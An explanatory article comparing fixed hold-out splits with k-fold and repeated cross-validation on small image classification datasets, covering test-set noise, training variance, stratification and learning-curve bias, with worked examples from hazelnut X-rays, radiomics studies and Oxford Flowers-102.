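# Fixed train/test splits and k-fold cross-validation: how the choice changes reported accuracy on small image classification datasets

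## How a small image dataset is turned into one accuracy figure

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as healthy and diseased leaves, or twenty species of moth. Its accuracy is the share of pictures it sorts correctly, so 180 correct out of 200 is an accuracy of 90%.

Researchers need labelled pictures, whose correct class a person has already recorded, both to train a classifier and to measure its accuracy. Researchers with a million pictures can set aside fifty thousand for measurement and still have plenty for training. Those with only a thousand can spare far fewer, and the accuracy they report depends a good deal on which pictures they use for training and which for testing. They usually divide the pictures in one of two ways. A fixed split, also called a hold-out split, separates them once into a training part and a test part. K-fold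 cross-validation divides them several times and averages the results.

Small datasets are common, especially where labelling takes an expert's time. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports that among the most-used 20% of datasets on OpenML, a public repository for machine learning data, more than half have fewer than 1,000 samples. In MedMNIST v2, a collection of 18 medical image datasets, the smallest quarter have between 780 and 1,633 samples each. Cross-validation is still the less common choice in some fields that work with such data. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 healthcare studies in which fewer than 14% reportedly used it.

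### Training, validation and test images

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the network's answers agree with the labels on a set of training images. Accuracy on those same images is of little use for judging how well the network will classify new ones. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is much simpler than a neural network, stores every training image and gives a new image the class of the stored one it most resembles. It scores 100% on its own training images, even if their labels were assigned at random, because each image most resembles itself.

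Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, points out that accuracy on the training images does not show whether a network has memorised them or learned something that applies to new images. Researchers therefore keep some images, called test images, out of training and use accuracy on them to estimate accuracy on new images.

Researchers often set aside a third group, the validation images, to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as how much the network's weights change at each step, and to decide when to stop training. They usually try several options and keep whichever scores best on these images. That score tends to overstate the network's accuracy because the option was chosen for doing well on those same images. The test images have to be kept out of these choices for the same reason.

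The terminology is not settled. Berrar (2024), in *Cross-validation*, uses "validation set" for the part that cross-validation holds back for scoring. Varoquaux and Colliot, in a 2023 chapter on evaluating models for medical diagnosis, note that regulators prefer "tuning set" for the images that guide choices. It is safest to classify images by how they are used, so any that helped to choose a setting are validation images, whatever the paper calls them.

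### One split, several folds, many splits

A researcher has 1,000 labelled images and a pretrained network, which has already been trained on a large collection of other pictures. The researcher fine-tunes the network, which means continuing its training on the new images. Suppose networks fine-tuned this way on 800 images have a true accuracy of 90%, meaning they would correctly classify 90% of an endless supply of new pictures of the same kind. In practice nobody knows the true accuracy, so the researcher has to estimate it.

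With a fixed split, the researcher shuffles the images, fine-tunes one network on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. Each test image counts for half a percentage point, so 183 correct predictions give an accuracy of 91.5%. The researcher never tests the network on the 800 training images. A different shuffle would put different images in the test set and produce a somewhat different accuracy. Many datasets come with a split chosen by the publisher so that everyone uses the same one.

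The 80/20 split is mostly habit. Raschka lists 60/40, 70/30 and 80/20 as common, with 90/10 for larger datasets, and Berrar puts the usual test share at 10% to 30%. Most applied work defaults to 80/20, or to five or ten folds, according to *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025), even though changing the number of folds can change which model ranks first.

In 5-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the shuffled images into five folds of 200. The researcher fine-tunes a pretrained network on folds two to five and tests it on fold one, then goes back to the original pretrained network, fine-tunes it on folds one, three, four and five, and tests it on fold two. After five rounds, every image has been used once for testing and four times for training. If the five networks classify 179, 184, 176, 182 and 181 images correctly, their accuracies are 89.5%, 92%, 88%, 91% and 90.5%.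 The cross-validated accuracy is the average, 90.2%. Because the folds are the same size, this equals the share of all images classified correctly, 902 out of 1,000.

Each of those rounds is an 80/20 split. A researcher who ran only one of them could have reported 92% from the second round or 88% from the third. This variation is the usual reason for preferring the average. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) moved from a single 80/20 split to 5-fold cross-validation because one split may reflect "sampling luck as much as genuine model quality".

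k-fold cross-validation on n images trains k networks on n(k − 1)/k images each. The test folds do not overlap, but the training sets do, and any two of the five training sets in the example share 600 of their 800 images. Raising k makes each training set larger and each test fold smaller. When k reaches its maximum, n, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Each network is then tested on a single image, and a dataset of 1,000 images requires 1,000 rounds of fine-tuning.

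Images are assigned to folds at random, so some researchers reshuffle them and repeat the whole procedure, which is called repeated k-fold cross-validation. Repeating 5-fold cross-validation ten times requires training 50 networks and tests every image ten times. Raschka gives the example of 100 repetitions, which yield 500 test folds to average over. Repeating leave-one-out would be pointless because reshuffling would produce the same splits.

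Repeated random splits, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, do not use folds. The researcher draws a random 80/20 split, trains and tests, repeats this with new independent splits, and averages the scores. Eve and colleagues see it as an advantage that the number of splits no longer depends on the size of the test set, so the researcher can stop or continue at will. The drawback is that some images are tested more often than others. Each image has a 20% chance of landing in the test set on each split, so after five splits about a third of the images (0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%) have never been tested, while others have been tested two or three times. After 20 splits, only about 12 of the 1,000 images remain untested.

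| Scheme, on 1,000 images | Networks trained | Training images for each | How often each image serves for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 80/20 split | 1 | 800 | Once for 200 images, never for 800 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 | 800 | Once |
| 10-fold cross-validation | 10 | 900 | Once |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 1,000 | 999 | Once |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated 10 times | 50 | 800 | 10 times |
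| 20 repeated random 80/20 splits | 20 | 800 | 4 times on average, a few images never |

The second column includes only the networks that produce a score, and tuning means training more. Any validation images must also come from the training part, so a researcher who uses 100 of 800 training images to decide when to stop trains the network on only the other 700.

### Stratification

A random split can give the training and test sets different class proportions. Raschka shows this with the Iris dataset, which has 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. In one random split, the 100 training flowers included 38, 28 and 34 of the three species, and the 50 test flowers included 12, 22 and 16. The second species therefore had the fewest training examples and the most test examples.

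Rare classes add to the problem. Berrar notes that when 100 cases, 80 positive and 20 negative, are split for 10-fold cross-validation, some folds may contain no negative cases. The chance of this is a little under one in ten for any given fold, so each run will have about one such fold on average. A classifier that always answered "positive" would score 100% on that fold.

Stratification prevents this by shuffling and dividing each class separately, so that every part keeps the class proportions of the whole dataset. In Berrar's example, each fold then holds eight positive and two negative cases. Stratification changes little on a large dataset with balanced classes, but it takes little extra effort, and Raschka recommends using it routinely. It balances only the variables the researcher chooses, so parts stratified by class can still differ in other ways. Varoquaux and Colliot advise medical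 researchers to check that the training and test sets are also similar in age, sex and relevant clinical variables.

### Which accuracy the figure estimates

Strictly speaking, the 91.5% from the fixed split and the 90.2% from cross-validation measure different things.

A trained model is a single network with fixed weights. A learning procedure is everything that turns a training set into such a network: the pretrained starting point, the fine-tuning, the search for good settings and the rule for stopping. Berrar summarizes this as "model = data + algorithm". Running the same procedure on a different 800 images, or with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), produces a different network, which may be slightly better or worse.

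A(S) is the true accuracy of the network that the procedure produces from training set S. A researcher may want to know A(S) for the training set in hand, which describes this trained network, or the average of A(S) over all the training sets of 800 images that could have been collected, which describes the learning procedure. If the 800 images in the fixed split happened to be unusually instructive, the network's true accuracy could be 91% while the procedure's average is still 90%.

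The fixed split measures the trained model most directly, since it tests that same network on images outside its training set. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, note that this gives an unbiased estimate of the network's error rate, which means it is right on average over many draws of test images. The estimate from any single draw may still be off, because 200 test images leave a fair amount of noise.

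The 91.5% describes the researcher's final network only if that is the network that was tested. Many researchers retrain on all 1,000 images after testing, which is reasonable because more training images usually help. But this leaves no images for testing the new network, and the 91.5% is the accuracy of the earlier one, which was trained by the same procedure on fewer images.

Accuracy on a fixed split can also be used to estimate how accurate the learning procedure is. Eve and colleagues point out that the average accuracy over random splits is an unbiased estimate for the procedure at the training size used, even with only one split. A single split is weak evidence, though, because it relies on one training set.

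Cross-validation provides more evidence about the training procedure than a single split does, because it runs the procedure on five training sets, although these overlap. It is less informative about any single network, since the 90.2% is an average over five networks. The researcher will typically discard all five and train a sixth on the full dataset. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) treats the figure as an estimate of the procedure's average performance and warns that the model trained on the observed data may be better or worse than this average.

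A cross-validation accuracy figure is not necessarily higher when the dataset happens to produce a better than average model. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise and fixed inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the full dataset. Two researchers with the same inputs and separately noisy outcomes could swap their estimates, and each would know just as much about their own model. The proof covers only that case. In simulations, Bates and colleagues saw similar behaviour for logistic regression, and a weak link between estimate and model when they added regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Fine-tuned networks differ greatly from linear regression, so for images the result is only a reason for caution.

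Which of the two accuracies matters depends on who will use the result. A hospital about to install a classifier needs to know how accurate that particular network is, and Varoquaux and Colliot recommend testing it on left-out data that represent the patients it will meet. Neither a fixed split nor cross-validation provides such data if all the images come from one source. In *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026) reviewed 278 studies of AI for the disease and found that only about 4% tested their models on an independent group of patients.

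Researchers who publish a new way of training classifiers usually want to measure how well the method works, because readers will apply it to their own images and never use the original network. "Our fine-tuning method reaches 91.5%" is a claim about the method. If the figure comes from one fixed split, it is based on only one of the many networks the method could have produced.

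## How far one random split can move the accuracy

The five rounds of cross-validation in the running example gave accuracies from 88% to 92%, although each round fine-tuned the same pretrained network on 800 images. The five networks may differ in true accuracy, but each was also tested on a different set of 200 images, and a set with more easy images produces a higher score. On small datasets, chance differences between test sets have a large effect on measured accuracy, and a short formula gives the size of this effect.

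### Noise from a limited number of test images

A network with a true accuracy p of 90% has a 90% chance of classifying a randomly picked new picture correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is p and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is p(1 − p), which here is 0.09.

For independent pictures the variances add up, so the number of correct answers on n pictures has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n turns it into an accuracy and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

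standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 200 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.09/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of random test sets give a result within 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 points, of the true accuracy. So a network with a true accuracy of 90% can score 86% or 94%, depending on which 200 images are in the test set.

The 88% and 92% from the running example both lie within one standard error of 90%. If a researcher tested a single network on five independent sets of 200 images, the highest and lowest scores would differ by 4.9 points on average. The four-point gap between the rounds is therefore no evidence that the five networks differ.

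In practice, researchers don't know the true accuracy, so they put the measured accuracy into the formula. For the 91.5% from the fixed split, the formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points, which is close enough. The table shows the standard error for other test sets, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Test images | True accuracy 70% | True accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points (± 12.7) | 4.2 points (± 8.3) |
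| 100 | 4.6 points (± 9.0) | 3.0 points (± 5.9) |
| 200 | 3.2 points (± 6.4) | 2.1 points (± 4.2) |
| 500 | 2.0 points (± 4.0) | 1.3 points (± 2.6) |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points (± 2.8) | 0.9 points (± 1.9) |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points (± 2.0) | 0.7 points (± 1.3) |

Halving the noise takes four times as many test images. The noise is larger at a true accuracy of 70% than at 90%, because it depends on p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy, and this is largest when p is 50%. With 50 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the range is approximate because a score cannot exceed 100%, so it can fall further below 90% than it can rise above it.

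The formula holds even if some pictures are harder than others, as long as the researcher picks them at random. It also requires the pictures to be independent. If a test set contains several photographs of one patient, the network will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the noise will be larger than the formula gives.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared the formula with actual results in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They repeatedly resampled the data for one image and two text classification tasks, retraining a network each time. In all three tasks, the standard deviation of the measured accuracies was close to the binomial value, so the limited size of the test set explained most of the variation. The image task was CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and each network trained on 40,000 pictures. Networks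 trained on a few hundred pictures can differ more from one another.

### Differences between trained networks

To include those differences, write A for the true accuracy of a network and Â for its measured accuracy on n test images. Two steps involve chance: training produces a network with some true accuracy A, and testing then adds noise to it. The law of total variance applies to this kind of two-step process. The total variance is the average variance from the testing step plus the variance of A itself:

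Var(Â) = E[A(1 − A)]/n + Var(A)

The first term is the test-set noise, where E is the average over networks. The second is the training variation, meaning the differences in true accuracy between networks trained on different images or with different random seeds.

The variances from the two sources add, so the larger source accounts for most of the total. If true accuracy varies between networks with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard deviation with 200 test images is √(2.1² + 1²), or 2.3 points, barely more than the 2.1 points of noise from the test images alone. With 2,000 test images, that noise falls to 0.7 points, and most of the total comes from differences between networks.

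There is no simple formula for Var(A), so researchers have to measure it by training many networks. The easiest way is to keep the images the same and change only the random seed. Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues did this in *Fair Comparison* (2021), training ten networks on each of several datasets of birds, dogs, cars and aircraft. All ten started from the same pretrained weights, so they differed only through random choices during training, such as the order, cropping and flipping of the images.

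Gwilliam and colleagues cut a set of bird photographs down to between one and ten training images for each of 200 species. Accuracy varied by several points from run to run, and the variation shrank as they added images. Accuracy on individual classes varied far more than overall accuracy. On some of the 555 classes in a larger bird dataset, one network was 35 points more accurate than another. They also point out that reporting only the best of ten trials can make a method appear to beat one that is better on average.

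In newer measurements on small image sets, accuracy can vary by a few points between training runs. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) trained a network from scratch 80 times on the same very small set of object images, and its accuracy averaged 58% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Fixing the seed would not have removed all of this variation, because graphics processors do not always carry out parallel calculations in the same order. *Backbone diversity beats text supervision* (2026), a study of plant disease recognition, used five seeds on two datasets. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points on PlantDoc, which has fewer training images per class, and at most 0.5 points on PlantWild.

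More training images usually make networks more alike, but the change may not be steady. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which applies the law of total variance to models that predict probabilities, warns that the variation between runs can jump at particular training set sizes. In the bird experiment, the variation on individual species rose until each species had about four training images, then fell.

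### Fifty seeds and fifty splits

Changing only the seed does not measure the effect of the training images. Kolev, Trouton and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*. The task was to sort small crops of scanning tunnelling microscope images, which show single atoms on a surface, by type of defect.

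In this few-shot setting, unlike in ordinary image classification, the network trains on some types of defect and then has to recognise other types from one or three labelled examples of each. Kolev and colleagues trained each method 50 times with different random starting weights and 50 times with different training/validation splits. They tested every network on 100 random rounds of classification and averaged the results. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation, in percent, for the three-example case.

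| Method | Silicon, 50 seeds | Silicon, 50 splits | Germanium, 50 seeds | Germanium, 50 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 98.0 ± 0.6 | 97.6 ± 1.0 | 59.8 ± 0.9 | 63.6 ± 2.7 |
| Matching network | 70.5 ± 7.3 | 79.2 ± 6.8 | 51.8 ± 3.2 | 53.5 ± 5.3 |
| Relation network | 57.5 ± 9.1 | 54.4 ± 11.1 | 45.1 ± 4.5 | 31.3 ± 5.4 |
| Simple shot | 93.5 ± 2.4 | 94.0 ± 1.9 | 57.1 ± 2.6 | 57.3 ± 1.8 |

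The splits changed only the training and validation data. The defect types used for testing stayed the same, so both sets of figures show training variation without the noise from drawing a new test set.

The effect of a new split depended on what it changed. Kolev and colleagues compared new splits with new seeds on three surfaces, with one or three examples, making six comparisons for each method. For the prototypical network, a new split moved whole types of defect between training and validation, and it caused more variation than a new seed in all six. For simple shot, a new split only exchanged individual pictures of the same types, and it caused less variation than a new seed in all six. A random split of an ordinary image dataset is more like the simple shot case, since every class stays in the training set.

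The method mattered even more. The relation network's accuracy varied by up to 11 points and the prototypical network's by less than 3. Kolev and colleagues think the relation network is less stable because it uses a second neural network to judge how similar two images are, which gives it more parameters to learn from the same few images.

A single training run can also be misleading. In the paper's main results, the matching network scored 94.5% ± 0.9% on silicon in one run, but its average over 50 seeds was 70.5%. The ± 0.9% covers only the choice of pictures during testing.

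### What more random seeds can reduce

Many researchers train with three or five seeds on one fixed split and report the average. Averaging reduces the variation from the seed but not the variation from the choice of training images, because every run uses the same images.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different seeds. Their average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best scored above 95%. To check whether the high-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so picking the best seed would have been almost useless.

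The scores varied because some test images are borderline. For example, about 36% of the networks classified one particular image correctly. Whether a given network classifies such an image correctly is close to random, and almost independent of whether it classifies the others correctly. Jordan calculated that this randomness alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was 20 times smaller than the variance in measured accuracy.

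Averaging over many seeds removes the random variation between runs, but the test set keeps the same mix of easy and hard images. For 10,000 images and an accuracy of 94.42%, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.23 points. Removing the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of 0.145 points, leaves √(0.23² − 0.145²), or about 0.18 points. So even 60,000 seeds would reduce the standard error by only about a fifth.

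Jordan's networks had plenty of training images and trained for a long time. When Jordan stopped training after only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points and the coin tosses explained only 0.22, so those networks did differ in quality. Networks trained from scratch on a few hundred images may differ in quality too, which would make extra seeds more useful.

On one medical dataset of moderate size, the choice of seed affected accuracy less than the choice of test images. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) used three seeds and a fixed test set of 656 photographs of the back of the eye. Accuracies were around 90%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.2 to 0.7 points. For the uncertainty from the test images, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points.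 Under a rule set in advance, a new method had to improve accuracy by more than the seed-to-seed noise, estimated at 0.45 points. That rule is stricter than the ones most papers use, but it leaves out the larger uncertainty from the test images.

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues compared these sources of randomness on five tasks, changing each source 200 times while keeping the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples or repeating the search for good settings.

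They then checked how precise an average is when a researcher changes only the starting weights between runs. Even in the best case, averaging up to 100 of these runs was about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything changed, including the data and the search for settings.

*Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) also found that accuracy varied more across splits than across seeds, using five datasets of linked items instead of images. The standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.50 points across seeds on a fixed split, and 0.56 to 1.00 points across splits.

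### 799 hazelnuts and five splits

Sportelli, Belcari and colleagues (2026), in *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images*, show what this means for a small dataset of 799 images, each of one hazelnut kernel. The task is to separate healthy kernels from those with rot, stink bug damage or other defects. The images come from 101 X-ray scans of up to eight kernels each. Kernels from the same scan may look alike for reasons unrelated to their quality, so Sportelli and colleagues always kept them in the same part of the split.

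They compared 17 methods, of which seven were single networks and ten combined the outputs of two. They trained and tested every method on five random splits, with 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The random seed for the starting weights was the same each time, so the differences between splits come from the data.

Because 81% of the kernels are defective, a program that always answered "defective" would be right 81% of the time. Sportelli and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of healthy kernels classified correctly and the percentage of defective kernels classified correctly. The same program would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

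The method that did best on average combined a small network trained from scratch with a larger pretrained one. Its balanced accuracy averaged 86.3% over the five splits but ranged from 83.8% to 88.9%.

| Split | Test kernels (healthy) | Average of all 17 methods | Best method overall | Highest score on this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 (40) | 86.9% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 127 (23) | 81.6% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
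| 3 | 126 (27) | 79.5% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 128 (26) | 84.4% | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| 5 | 128 (20) | 81.7% | 88.9% | 89.6% |

The methods' accuracies tended to rise and fall together across splits. All 17 methods scored higher on the first split than on the third, and their average accuracy dropped by 7.4 points between the two. This drop is larger than the 5.1-point gap between the best and worst methods when each is averaged over all five splits.

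No method won every split, and the best one overall came first only on the third. A small network won the second split with 88.9% but scored 74.9% on the third, and on average it ranked fifteenth out of 17. Sportelli and colleagues conclude that rankings based on a single split would be unreliable here.

The small number of healthy kernels explains much of this. The fifth split has only 20, so misclassifying one lowers balanced accuracy by 2.5 points, while misclassifying a defective kernel lowers it by less than half a point.

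By the binomial formula, the standard error of balanced accuracy is half the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the two classes. An average test set had 27 healthy and 100 defective kernels, and the best method correctly classified 93.1% of the healthy kernels and 79.4% of the defective ones. This gives a standard error of 3.2 points. A more typical method, with 83% in both classes, would have a standard error of 4.1 points. Sportelli and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.8 points for the best method and 3.5 points on average.

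Test-set noise alone could therefore account for all the variation in the table. That doesn't prove the networks were equally good on every split, because five splits are too few to measure a standard deviation well. Each split also had its own validation images, which determined when training stopped and the confidence threshold for labeling a kernel defective. For the best method, that threshold ranged from 0.42 to 0.78.

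Changing a few labels had a similar effect. After a first round of experiments, experts re-examined some of the kernels and changed 15 labels from defective to healthy. Sportelli and colleagues then repeated all the training and testing on the same five splits. Averaged over the splits and methods, balanced accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. But on the first split all 17 methods improved, most of them by about 6 points. On the other splits, individual results rose by as much as 8.8 points or fell by as much as 8.2. The average standard deviation across splits stayed at about 3.5 points.

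Sportelli and colleagues also repeated the benchmark after splitting the images individually, so kernels from one scan could be in both the training and the test set. The average score over the 17 methods was 81.5%, compared with 82.8% when they kept the scans together, even though the overlap might be expected to raise scores by letting the networks learn to recognise the scan.

The scores show no sign of inflation from shared scans, but this is weak evidence that sharing them is harmless. Judging by how much the split averages in the table vary, the 82.8% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The two figures differ by no more than that, and an advantage of a point or two from shared scans could easily have gone unnoticed. Sportelli and colleagues kept the scans together for their main results.

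### A thousand splits of the same patients

An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, made 1,000 random splits of brain scan data for each of two tasks, with 70% of the patients for training and 30% for testing. They trained simple statistical models on measurements taken from the scans, such as the shape of a tumour, instead of training networks on the images themselves.

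The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient from one group higher than one from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The easier task, telling two kinds of brain tumour apart in 167 patients, had an average AUC of 0.928 with a standard deviation of 0.038. The harder task, grading another kind of tumour in 258 patients, had an average of 0.799 with a standard deviation of 0.045.

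With half the patients, the standard deviations rose to 0.072 and 0.073. Halving the test set should increase them by a factor of about 1.4. The rest of the increase comes from the smaller training sets, because they produced less accurate models, and less accurate models have noisier scores.

Some individual splits were badly misleading. On one split of the harder task, cross-validation within the training patients gave an AUC of 0.882, but the test patients gave 0.667. On another, the figures were 0.709 and 0.911 respectively. The two figures tend to move in opposite directions because the patients all come from one pool, so when more of the difficult cases land in the test set, fewer are left in the training set.

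*Classification performance bias between training and test sets* (2023) found the same trade-off in mammograms from 700 women with an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer. Balancing the training and test sets for age, lesion size and the share of patients with invasive disease reduced the trade-off only slightly.

Other factors can affect results more than the split does. *Comparative performances of machine learning algorithms in radiomics and impacting factors* (2023) compared many combinations of methods on ten datasets of measurements from medical images, and the split explained only 9% of the variation in performance. The dataset mattered most, and within a dataset, the choice of classifier mattered most. A bad classifier will usually look bad on any split. The split decides the ranking when the candidates are close, as with the seven best hazelnut methods, whose averages were within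 3.2 points of each other.

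## Why the two methods can report different average accuracies

Test-set noise and training variation push a score up or down at random, so their effect shrinks as a researcher averages over more splits. Other differences between methods remain no matter how many splits are averaged. In the running example, a fixed 80/20 split and 5-fold cross-validation have no such difference. If the researcher collected 1,000 new images many times and used both methods each time, both would average 90%, because both train networks on 800 images and test them on images from the same source. The averages differ mainly when one method trains on more images than the other. They can also differ because the methods test on different kinds of images, or because of how the researcher combines the fold scores.

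### The learning curve

A learning curve gives the average true accuracy of a learning procedure, a(m), for each number of training images m. It usually rises steeply at first and then levels off. With k folds, each network trains on n(k − 1)/k of the n images, which is 50% of them for two folds, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Over many datasets, the cross-validated accuracy therefore averages a(n(k − 1)/k). Most researchers then train a final network on all n images, and those networks average a(n). The difference is the bias of the estimate:

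bias = a(n(k − 1)/k) − a(n)

While the curve is still rising, the bias is negative, and statisticians call the estimate pessimistic. The size of the bias depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose the error rate in the running example is proportional to 1/√m, so quadrupling the number of training images halves it. The error rate is 10% at 800 images, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Scheme, on 1,000 images | Training images | Average accuracy | Shortfall against training on all 1,000 |
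|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold cross-validation | 500 | 87.4% | 3.7 points |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 800 | 90.0% | 1.1 points |
| 10-fold cross-validation | 900 | 90.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20-fold cross-validation | 950 | 90.8% | 0.2 points |
| Final network | 1,000 | 91.1% | none |

On this curve, the networks in 5-fold cross-validation make about 12% more errors than the final network, and those in 10-fold cross-validation make about 5% more. Cross-validation therefore underestimates accuracy by more percentage points on harder tasks. If the final network had an error rate of 30%, the 5-fold accuracy estimate would be 3.5 percentage points too low.

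If the researcher retrains on all the images after testing, a fixed 80/20 split underestimates the final network's accuracy by as much as 5-fold cross-validation does, on average, because both methods train on 80% of the images. There is no such underestimate if the researcher keeps the tested network. In this example, 10-fold cross-validation gives an average accuracy 0.6 points higher than a fixed 80/20 split for the same training procedure, because it trains each network on 90% of the images.

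Researchers can estimate the slope of the learning curve on their own data by also training on half of the training images. If accuracy barely drops, the curve is nearly flat and the bias is small. If it drops by several points, as it would here (from 90% to about 86%), the number of folds will noticeably affect the reported accuracy.

### Where the ten-fold habit comes from

*A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995) is the standard reference for choosing k. It reports more than half a million runs of two simple learning methods: C4.5, which builds decision trees, and naive Bayes, which combines separate statistics for each feature. The data were tables of measurements, not images.

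Kohavi chose six datasets on which accuracy was still improving beyond 100 training cases, and added a seventh with random labels. From each, Kohavi drew a small sample, ran cross-validation inside it, and used the rest of the dataset to measure the accuracy of a model trained on the whole sample. The cross-validated estimates were too low with two and five folds, especially where the learning curve was steep. Most were reasonably good with ten folds, and the estimates had almost no bias with 20.

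Stratified cross-validation underestimated accuracy less than the unstratified version. On a soybean dataset with many classes, its accuracy estimate was 7% higher with two folds. On a vehicle dataset, it was 2.8% higher with two folds and 1.9% higher with five.

Kohavi recommended ten stratified folds for choosing between models, even when researchers have the computing power for more. Ten folds give more biased estimates than 20, but Kohavi was willing to accept some bias in return for steadier estimates. A bias that lowers every model's score equally does not change their ranking. However, the bias is equal only if the models' learning curves are roughly parallel. A large network might do worse than a small one with 500 training images but better with 1,000, and 2-fold cross-validation on 1,000 images would then favour the wrong one.

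Kohavi notes that Breiman and colleagues had already settled on ten folds for their decision tree program in 1984. Martin and Hirschberg (1996) also found that ten or more folds seemed best, and Riddle (1998) taught Kohavi's result to students in Auckland. SLDS LMU's university course *Introduction to Machine Learning* now describes both five and ten folds as standard. The course and Raschka both advise against hold-out splits for small datasets, and the course also warns against using few folds when data are scarce.

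The argument about bias carries over to image classifiers, because it assumes only that accuracy rises with more training data. The choice of ten folds is less well supported for them, since a fine-tuned network may have a much flatter or steeper learning curve than a decision tree on soybean data. Accuracy can also fall as the training set grows, in which case cross-validation overestimates it. Riddle warned that accuracy does not always change smoothly with the amount of data, and in Kohavi's experiments naive Bayes lost more than four points on the vehicle data as the training set grew.

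Statisticians have also tried to correct the bias with a formula. The .632 bootstrap draws n cases with replacement from a dataset of n, trains on the roughly 63.2% of distinct cases drawn, and tests on the rest. Training on so few distinct cases tends to make the measured accuracy too low, so the method multiplies it by 0.632 and adds 0.368 times the accuracy on the training data. Kohavi shows that this fails for a model that memorises its training data. With two equally common classes and random labels, true accuracy is 50% but training accuracy is 100%, and the formula gives 68.4%. Fine-tuned networks often classify nearly all their training images correctly, so the formula can overstate their accuracy too. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) proposed a revised rule, .632+, which clearly outperformed cross-validation in a set of 24 simulation experiments.

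### Oxford Flowers-102

Two published results can differ far more in their number of training images than five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation do. Oxford Flowers-102 has 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower, with 40 to 258 photographs of each. TensorFlow's catalogue describes its official split as ten images per class for training, ten per class for validation and the other 6,149 for testing. Many users think these proportions are backwards. The documentation of an R package, *oxford flowers dataset*, says there are "far too many images in the test set" and suggests making other splits.

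People have done so, and several versions now share a name. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "oxford-flowers"* lists 7,169 training and 1,020 test images. The sizes suggest that someone added the official test images to one of the two small sets and kept the other for testing. A forum user who posted *Flowers102 Train/Val/Test is 1020 / 1020 / 6149 samples* noticed the mismatch only because training finished sooner than expected. PyTorch's image library had loaded the official split, while the reference code used the Hugging Face version.

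According to a reply in a GitHub discussion that hankyul2 started, it is also fairly common for researchers to train on the official training and validation images together.

| Protocol | Training images | Per class, on average | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official split | 1,020, plus 1,020 for validation | 10 | 6,149 |
| Training and validation sets merged | 2,040 | 20 | 6,149 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | about 6,551 | 64 | about 1,638 per fold |
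| Hugging Face version | 7,169 | 70 | 1,020 |

Switching from the official split to 5-fold cross-validation therefore means training on more than six times as many images. Published figures for two related networks give a rough idea of the effect. *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition* (2023) reports 87.7% for ResNet-18 with the official ten training images per class. In *AutoFCL*, Basha, Vinakota and colleagues (2020) report 97.2% for the larger ResNet-50, trained on 80% of the dataset, the same share as in each round of 5-fold cross-validation.

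If error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images, increasing that number from 1,020 to 6,551 would raise an accuracy of 87.7% to about 95%. That would explain about seven of the 9.5 points between the two figures. The estimate is rough because the networks and training methods also differ, and both matter a great deal on this dataset. On the official split, a network proposed in the 2023 paper scored 94.9%, seven points above ResNet-18. The five networks that Basha and colleagues trained on 80% of the images scored between 41.3% and 98.8%.

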